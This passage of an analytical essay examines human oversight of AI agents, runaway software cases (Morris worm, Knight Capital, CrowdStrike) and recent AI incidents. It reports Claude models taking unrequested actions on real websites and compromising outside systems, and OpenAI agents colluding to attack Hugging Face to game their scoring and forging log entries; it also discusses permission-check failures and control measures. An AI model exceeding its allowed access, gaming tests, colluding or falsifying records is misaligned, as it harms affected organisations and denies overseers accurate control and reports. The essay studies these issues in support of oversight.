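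In 2023 Lanier published an essay in The New Yorker called "There Is No A.I." He told Read that he regards a language model as a mash-up of things people have made, and so as a form of collaboration between them. He wants developers to trace outputs back to the people whose work shaped them, and to pay those whose contributions mattered most. Lanier's USC Annenberg essay *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down* adds that developers could find ways to turn off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources, which he thinks is more promising than persuading a creature not to hurt us. He declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because it treated AI as an alien being, and he couldn't see how anyone would regulate one.

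Lanier has kept to this view. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports an April lecture in which he blamed the erasure of human contributors for the idea of AI as an "alien angel". *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) discusses his appearance on the StarTalk podcast in June. TechRadar's *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI* quotes him saying on another podcast that however autonomous an AI system is, "some human has to be responsible for what it does".

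Read asked him whether this was just a comforting way to talk. He replied that it demands more of people than awe does, and he also said that we might "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". His account gives developers something to do about training data, but it helps less with agents. If an agent deletes a company's database, tracing its words back to their human sources won't restore the data, and it is more useful to ask who gave the agent the password.

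### High automation with high control

Engineers have often placed automation and human control at opposite ends of one scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the list had misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, but its owner previews the picture, can touch the screen to move the focus, and decides when to shoot. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review, places this work in the tradition of Engelbart and his tools.

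Shneiderman's most detailed example is a pump that gives morphine to patients after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, and a more automated one could choose doses from sensor readings, but sensors can't measure the patient's pain. Many hospitals instead let the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose. The pump then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours. Shneiderman would increase both automation and human control. He would add software that adjusts doses to the patient's condition, an explanation whenever the pump blocks a dose, and a control centre where staff watch hundreds of pumps and review the records.

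He makes exceptions to the need for human control. Nobody has time to approve an airbag's deployment, so its safety has to come from careful design and testing. Too much human control can also cause deaths, which is why a jet's reverse thrusters won't engage until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman acknowledges that his framework is incomplete because nobody has objective measures of control. Without them, a company can add a stop button and call its product controllable. His successful examples are also mostly devices with a narrow job, whose users notice mistakes immediately, as when a lift stops at the wrong floor. A coding agent may make 500 changes before anybody looks, so controlling it has to mean choosing its goal, limiting what it can access, and being able to stop it and undo its work.

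### How much to hand over

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to say where the limit on agents' autonomy should be. They ranked agents by what the model decides.

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything else |
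| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions it can choose from |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing that the agent cannot get round |

In the first four rows, developers wrote all the code that the agent can use, so they can block a dangerous action, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to take such an action that they didn't anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values and concluded that risks to safety, privacy and security rise as people hand over control. They also described a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing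 separate warning systems.

The general direction of the paper's argument is convincing, but the paper reviews research, surveys and product claims and does not measure harm. Its conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to reconcile with its own finding that efficiency can rise with autonomy. The paper defines the agents it opposes as those that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and the constraints are the most important part of that definition. Ordinary coding agents now routinely write and run new code, often inside a restricted environment, and a weakly restricted agent that writes no code could still empty a bank account.

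In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against the opposite extreme, requiring a person to approve every action. They argued that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer methods that other engineers already use, including audits, alarms that call a person when something unusual happens, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. Their underlying claim is that power matters more than intelligence, because a very capable system with access to nothing can't do much.

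*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, calls it "deeply wrong" to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The disagreement is about whether the limits will hold. A permission system is also software, so an agent that is good at finding security holes may find one there. Borrowing methods from cybersecurity is sensible, but unlike most intruders, an agent already works inside the system with its owner's password.

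### Four features

These proposals overlap enough to yield a short specification.

| Feature | Example | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent that answers billing questions can read accounts but not change them | The damage one mistake can do | Users widen the permissions to save time |
| Reversible actions | Deleted files stay recoverable for a month | How long the damage lasts | Nobody can unsend an email or take back a leaked secret |
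| Visible reasons | The agent shows its plan and keeps a record of every command | How long a mistake stays hidden | The stated reasons may be incomplete or false |
| A person who answers for the result | A named manager approves the agent's permissions | Careless decisions to deploy it | The manager may have no practical way to intervene |

The features work together by multiplication. Suppose an agent takes $N$ actions, a share $h$ of them harmful. Reviewers catch a share $c$ of the harmful ones, and a share $i$ of the rest can't be undone. The expected number of lasting harms is

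$$N \times h \times (1-c) \times i.$$

If an agent takes 10,000 actions, one in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers catch half of those and a fifth of the rest are irreversible, then an average of one irreversible harmful action gets through. Making half the irreversible actions reversible reduces that to 0.5. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 50% to 75% has the same effect but may be much harder. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An agent with an administrator's password could make them all fail together by widening its own permissions, deleting the backups and erasing the record of its actions.

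### When people check machines

The best controlled evidence on people working with AI comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, an AI program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

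| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms did not increase, and the work of reading images fell by 44% in interim results. This is Shneiderman's combination in practice, with a lot of automation and a radiologist still deciding whom to call back.

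Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, and a few might never have caused illness. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it had no group in which the program worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

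*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the program is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The two studies are compatible, because if a program is seldom wrong, people who rely on it too much will still do better on average. The harm appears only in the rare failures, which are the cases that matter for a runaway process.

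*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, $c$ the share of its mistakes that a person corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrules. The pair's accuracy is

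$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c,$$

which is better than the AI alone only if $f$ is less than $c(1-a)/a$. Suppose the person corrects half of the mistakes.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Right answers the person can overrule before the pair does worse |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

As AI improves, its supervisors have to become much more discerning to raise the accuracy of its decisions. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though wrongly refusing a harmless command may waste a minute and allowing a dangerous one may destroy a month's work. A supervisor who lowers average accuracy can therefore still be worth having.

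Supervisors may also get worse with time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics whose doctors had started using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so another change at the clinics may explain the fall. But Shneiderman had already listed loss of skill and the difficulty of staying alert as problems he could not solve.

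### How people supervise agents

Agents are harder to supervise than an image reader because they act as well as advise. The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and agents that its customers built. By default, Claude Code then asked permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the next.)

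Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a turn without permission requests may include many more actions, so interruptions per action could have fallen. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures are evidence that somebody was there, which is necessary for supervision, but not that the person would have noticed something dangerous.

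The company also examined about a million actions by agents, most of them customers' own. Some human involvement was apparent in 73% of the actions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so they were least involved where mistakes were probably hardest to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

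Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is useful, but it can't replace an outside check, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Six months later Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described human approval much less favourably. Users had approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. To test how useful approval was, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared their decisions with those of an automated check.

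| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Using both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers also tired, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

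Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code and might have taken more care if mistakes had affected them. But the gap is too large for these objections to explain, and the 97% approval rate came from real users. Rarity alone doesn't explain the failure either, because cancers are also rare in mammograms (screening found them in about six of every 1,000 women in the Swedish trial). Looking for cancers is the radiologist's job, whereas a permission request interrupts the programmer's.

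More encouragingly, the same report found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger, but users were evidently reading the plans. Having people approve a plan once, and leaving routine commands to an automated check, uses human review where people actually pay attention.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. The software is now more autonomous under the definition used here, since nobody approves each action, and on this evidence it is also safer than under the previous arrangement. But the check missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An automated check may also share blind spots with the agent it checks, whereas a person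 makes different mistakes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether competition wears supervision away

The main objection to human-centred design comes from Hendrycks, who argues that supervision takes time and money, so firms that drop it outcompete those that keep it. The Claude Code figures give this some support. Anthropic reports that business users of the automated mode submit about 25% more finished changes, though heavier users may simply be more likely to choose that mode. Supervision can also erode without competition between firms. Individual programmers switched off the permission requests because they found them annoying.

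Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to the bottom are old and that governments know how to end them. Steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies all cut corners on safety while other people suffered the consequences, and stopped when regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber sold its self-driving unit. A sample of four or five companies is too small to prove that caution caused success, but the mechanism is reasonable.

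Suppose one action in 10,000 causes $5,000 of damage, an average liability of 50 cents per action, and a review costs 10 cents.

| Share of the damage that reviewers prevent | Saving per action if the firm pays for all damage | If it pays for a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 7 cents | 1 cent |
| 50% | 25 cents | 5 cents |
| 89% | 45 cents | 9 cents |

A firm that pays only a fifth of the damage never finds a 10-cent review worthwhile, while a firm that pays for all of it will buy a good review but not a bad one. Liability therefore encourages firms to buy supervision that works, whether or not a human does it. This incentive is limited because a firm can't pay out more than it owns, and a true runaway process could do far more damage than that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company had also destroyed civilisation.

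Their own counterexample is social media, where it is hard to prove which product caused which harm, and competition did push companies towards more aggressive recommendations. Harm from agents is easier to trace in some cases than in others. A good log can show which agent deleted a database, but it will help much less when thousands of agents from different firms move a market together. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their reply doesn't cover the competitors who would be hardest to restrain.

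Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and it mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. Such a rule does little if a company can satisfy it with a person who approves 97% of requests. Regulators could instead require results and check them by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the supervisors catch. Airports test their staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

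Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on timing. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement would follow the usual slow pattern. AI adoption in coding has since moved quickly. According to an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

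Product design may be the quickest remedy, because a default setting reaches millions of users without a new law. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the automated check because constant requests for approval had been driving its engineers to bypass permissions completely. When the safer setting is also less irritating, competition no longer discourages companies from offering it. Better design won't help with safeguards that are inherently slow, such as a three-month review of a new model.

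### Which routes it could stop

The deliberate-design route gives people real points of control. A company can require a named person's approval before its AI systems start a training run, use more chips or release a successor. These decisions are few and large, so they are more like the plans that users read than the commands they approve with little scrutiny. But approval gives little control if the person can't understand the successor, and publishing a model's weights, like sending an email, can't be undone.

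On the selection route, supervisors can decline to copy systems that misbehave, but only if they notice the misbehaviour. Rubber-stamping is in one respect worse than no supervision, because it certifies the systems whose misbehaviour supervisors miss. Good records and planted tests matter most here.

Narrow permissions are the most effective safeguard against copying and feedback loops. An agent that can't install software on other machines, use stored passwords or rent computing power can't spread by itself, and a circuit breaker can halt a loop faster than a person could. Reversibility helps less, because restoring one machine doesn't remove the copies on others.

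If only some developers adopt these features, the result depends on the route to loss of control. One laboratory that hands the whole process to its AI can keep a self-improvement loop going whatever its rivals do, though they may have time to respond if that laboratory is well behind. If the route is competitive selection, how quickly careless developers gain ground depends on how much supervision disadvantages their competitors.

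Copying is more forgiving. Suppose a self-copying agent would leave $R$ new copies on average if every machine let it in, and a share $m$ of machines block it. If it picks machines at random, it dies out when

$$R(1-m) < 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad m > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

Protecting half the machines is enough to stop the spread when $R = 2$, but when $R = 10$ it takes 90%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. An agent that looked for unprotected machines would spread more easily than one that chose machines at random. One that could earn money could rent computers instead of breaking into them, so the companies that rent them out would have to know who or what was paying.

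## Software that ran out of control in the field

A self-copying program can spread without being clever, and the best-documented cases of software running out of control involved very simple programs. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger generally comes from machines that are too dumb rather than too smart.

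Bundy based his argument on the narrowness of the AI systems of his time. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, needed a person to move the pieces. People tend to assume that a machine that beats everyone at Go must be sensible in other ways, so they use such machines where they don't work. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it wasn't designed to handle. Bundy thought such mistakes threaten individuals and not humanity, unless people are foolish enough to give a dumb machine control of weapons of mass destruction.

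Bundy thought the United States had come close with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 proposal to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had to act within seconds, too fast for a person to approve its response. He and many other computer scientists argued that it would probably react to a false alarm and start the war it was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people were there to stop any retaliation.

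Bundy's expectation that AI would remain a "zoo" of specialised machines has dated, because a single model can now do many kinds of work. But his point about harm applies to any program, narrow or general, that people give more power than its judgement justifies. It also conflicts with Lanier's view that bad software is a kind of insurance, since a fault can cause harm as well as stop a program before it does any. Real failures show how often each happens.

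### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the Internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, and it damaged no files.

The appeals court that upheld his conviction explained what went wrong. The worm checked whether each computer it reached was already running a copy, and normally moved on if it was. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He expected few surplus copies to build up, because shutting down a computer killed the worm and people shut their computers down every week or two. But copies did build up, because he had badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer.

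Suppose each copy contacts $q$ infected computers a day and survives for $L$ days. The number of surplus copies it leaves is

$$R = \frac{qL}{7}.$$

If $L$ is 10 and a copy makes one contact every two days, $R$ is about 0.7 and the surplus dies out. At 100 contacts a day, $R$ is over 140. Whether Morris's rule was harmless or disastrous depended on the contact rate, which he had guessed.

The surplus copies slowed computers until they were useless. The usual estimate, a rough guess made at the time, is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet. Morris asked a friend at Harvard for help, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm's code, and the Berkeley group circulated the first steps for stopping it within about 12 hours. Some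 sites had protected themselves by disconnecting, which also cut them off from the fixes.

The worm could run on only two families of computer, and this brittleness limited the harm somewhat. But the one-in-seven rule worked as Morris had written it and did not cause the worm to fail.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. Its trading program split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to the 2013 findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, the program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not check whether the function still worked.

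In July 2012 they added a feature that reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. They installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the signal started the old function on the eighth server. The function no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers too. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

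Lanier's account of lock-in and untidy code fits this case well, but the bad code did not protect anybody. The change in 2005 broke the only part of the function that would have stopped it. Like many of the mutated programs in the laboratory, Knight's program kept running and gave wrong answers, in this case while trading with real money.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine data file to Windows computers that used its software. The file made the software check a 21st input when it had received only 20, and the software crashed trying to read the missing one. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files had a fault and failed to reject this one.

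The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the crashed computers, because they couldn't start up to download a correction. Technicians had to delete the file from many of them by hand, and it took about ten days to get 99% of them running again.

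Here brittleness caused the harm directly. The software halted on an unfamiliar input, which is safe only if nobody depends on the machine. The damage was limited because the computers did not infect one another, so the outage stopped spreading once CrowdStrike stopped sending the file. The company now releases such files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the same computers first, it would have disabled about 85,000.

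| | Morris worm | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What multiplied | Copies of the program | Orders for shares | Copies of a faulty file, sent by its maker |
| Time before people began to contain it | About 12 hours | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Scale | Perhaps 6,000 computers | Over $460 million lost | About 8.5 million computers |
| Effect of brittleness | Kept the worm off most types of computer | Disabled the function's stopping rule | Crashed the computers |

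None of these programs improved itself. The last copy of the worm was no better at spreading than the first, Knight's function was at least nine years old, and CrowdStrike sent the same file to every computer. All three ran out of control through copying or feedback, which brittleness was never expected to block. They support Bundy's claim that dumb programs do serious harm when people give them speed and reach, but they are poor evidence about machines that design their successors, because none of them could design anything.

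### Have computer viruses evolved?

Self-copying programs have spread on real computers since the early 1980s, so they are the longest-running test of whether software evolves by itself outside the laboratory.

New versions of runaway software have nearly always come from people. The "I love you" virus was a readable script that anyone could edit, and dozens of variants appeared within weeks. The makers of Conficker, a 2008 worm, released several upgrades. Mirai infected cameras and home routers, and other people adapted it after its author published the code in 2016.

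Since the early 1990s, some computer viruses have changed their appearance with each copy so that antivirus programs won't recognise them. A person wrote the procedure that generates these disguises, although the changes look like mutation. Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször concluded in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008) that each new copy of such a virus still did exactly what its ancestor did.

In the 1990s, the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described how Microsoft Word, when copying viruses that spread through its documents, sometimes damaged them by accident. Some of the damaged viruses kept spreading, and researchers had to catalogue them as new variants. None is known to have gained a useful ability this way.

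Lanier would explain the lack of evolution by saying that small changes break programs. But some of Word's damaged viruses survived, as did many of the randomly changed programs in the laboratory. A better explanation is that computers copy too accurately. The Slammer worm of January 2003 fitted into a single packet of data and infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Stone and Partridge had estimated in 2000 that the Internet's error checks miss a damaged packet once in every 16 million to 10 billion packets. Even at the highest of those rates, the expected number of altered copies among 75,000 infections is

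$$\frac{75{,}000}{16{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.005.$$

The whole outbreak therefore had about a 1 in 200 chance of producing even one mutant through an undetected transmission error. Memory faults would have added a few more mutants, but selection would still have had almost no variation to act on.

The record therefore supports Lanier's forecast better than his reason for it. In four decades, no known virus has evolved a new ability in the wild without a programmer's help. This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary software doesn't evolve spontaneously, though analysts could easily overlook a mutant that behaved like its parent. It is only weak evidence that brittleness prevented such evolution. Even without evolving, software that copies itself can be hard to get rid of. Conficker was still running on hundreds of thousands of computers ten years after its release.

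Language models could supply the missing variation by rewriting a program's code, so the program could change without a copying error. In November 2025 Google's security researchers described an experimental malicious program that used a language model to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. They found that it was unfinished and could not yet break into anything.

### Agents on real websites

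On 9 October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that nobody had requested. They submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted data and ran commands on someone else's server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It classed most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

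The false tip looks more like Bundy's kind of failure. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It treated a form that grieving families rely on as practice material, filling it in as someone who might have information. It did not defeat any safeguard to do this. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported their criticism of the delay.

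Anthropic regards four earlier incidents as much more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no Internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

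The models pursued only the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found that some of them tried to stop. None tried to hide what it had done. The false instructions explain only part of their behaviour. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

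A larger incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

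Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored, though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

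The attack resulted from a mistake about scoring. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the exercises, but they held back because they believed the scoring program also checked how they had found the answers. METR understood that OpenAI had not set up any such check, in which case simple cheating would have worked. Bundy's choice between too smart and too dumb doesn't fit these agents, which were skilled enough to break into another company's computers but mistaken about their reason for doing so.

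No agent rewrote its own weights, and OpenAI had launched all of them, but the group became more capable over several days because its members shared tools and findings. METR thought that agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones alone. The group's progress was closer to self-improvement than anything in the three older cases, though the investigators never saw the agents find a general method for fooling the scoring program, which was their main aim. When the attack began, 533 agents had been in contact with the group for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in, much as cheating spread among the agents in Vaid's experiments.

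Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended at the same time for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that, but METR's investigation did not cover this period.

### What happens at an obstacle

When older software can't do something, it usually halts, reports an error or repeats the same attempt. The Morris worm had several ways into a computer, but Morris had written all of them, and the worm could not invent another. An agent can read the error message, work out what blocked it and try something different.

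Repeated attempts weaken any barrier that works only most of the time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the barrier, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^k$.

| Different attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A program that stops at the first refusal stays in the top row of the table, while an agent that keeps trying moves down it, and hundreds of agents that share their results can move down it quickly. But the attempts are not always independent. Without a network connection, they all fail for the same reason. That is why cutting off access worked for Hugging Face, and why Anthropic switched off live Internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its new monitoring was reliable.

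Lanier's accidental brake depended on software stopping when it met an obstacle. It was never complete, since Knight's program met no obstacle while the exchanges accepted its orders. Agents weaken the brake further because customers want them to keep working when something goes wrong. A coding agent that stopped at every missing file would be nearly useless. Developers therefore have to train agents to keep trying when a tool fails but to stop at limits that somebody set on purpose, and an agent may see the same error message in both cases.

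The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with Internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs and took none in the other 34.

### What incident records leave out

The British figure of 9 in 43 is unusual because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of records reviewed, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Even the British figure is imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 35%. It also comes from a model that had been told to attack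 computer systems and was running without its normal safeguards, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude misbehaves in an office.

Undetected cases are a bigger problem for agents than for older software. People affected by the Morris worm or the CrowdStrike file noticed at once because their computers stopped working, but an agent can get round a restriction while everything keeps running. One of Anthropic's four serious incidents took place in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. A first search of about 141,000 records had missed the incident because it left out the set containing it. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of Internet access, and found no other case as serious. The search was thorough, but it would have missed any kind of misconduct that Claude doesn't recognise.

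If searches find a share $d$ of all incidents, the true number is on average the number found divided by $d$. Four known incidents would mean about five in total if $d$ is 80%, but 40 if it is 10%. We can't estimate $d$ from the known incidents alone. Anthropic could estimate it by planting fake incidents among the records and counting how many the searches find, as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

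Agents may also tamper with the records. About 7% of the agent records in the Hugging Face investigation contained deliberate false entries by the agents. The false entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The forgeries were meant for the scoring program. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

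Public records of software failures include almost no near misses. Before the market opened on the morning of Knight's losses, its computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the old function, but nobody acted on them. The public knows about those e-mails only because the firm then lost a fortune and regulators investigated. If somebody had read one in time and switched off the eighth server, the public would probably never have heard of the error. CrowdStrike had sent out several earlier files with the same mismatch, which did no harm because none of them used the 21st input. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, so investigators can study failures that somebody caught as well as those that ended in a crash.

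## How far AI now speeds up its own development

The agents that attacked Hugging Face became more effective by sharing what they learned, but none built a successor. Evidence on whether AI helps build its successors comes mostly from the laboratories' private records of code, computing power and test scores. In November 2026 METR published a detailed assessment of one laboratory's records. The forecasts Lanier and Kurzweil made at the start of the century are public, and some are now old enough to score.

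### The forecasts of 2000 and 2001

Lanier expected a planet of helpdesks, with people employed to keep computers running, if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre. Hardware has improved for the twenty-six years since. He was wrong about employment, because only about one American worker in thirty has a computing or mathematical job, and only some of them keep machines running. He was closer on software quality, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. But he made an exception for "unforeseen intellectual achievements". If trained neural networks count as one, his forecast never applied, and an exception that broad makes the forecast very hard to disprove.

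In his 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computing would match the raw capacity of the human brain by 2020. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had put that capacity at about 20 million billion calculations a second. A graphics card that cost $700 in 2020 could do about 30 trillion, so by his own figure he was off by a factor of several hundred. But nobody knows how much computation a brain does. In a 2020 report for the research funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith favoured a range from 10 trillion to 100 million billion operations a second, and the card falls just inside it. Kurzweil was clearly wrong that by 2020 computers would be embedded in our surroundings instead of coming in rectangular forms like notebooks.

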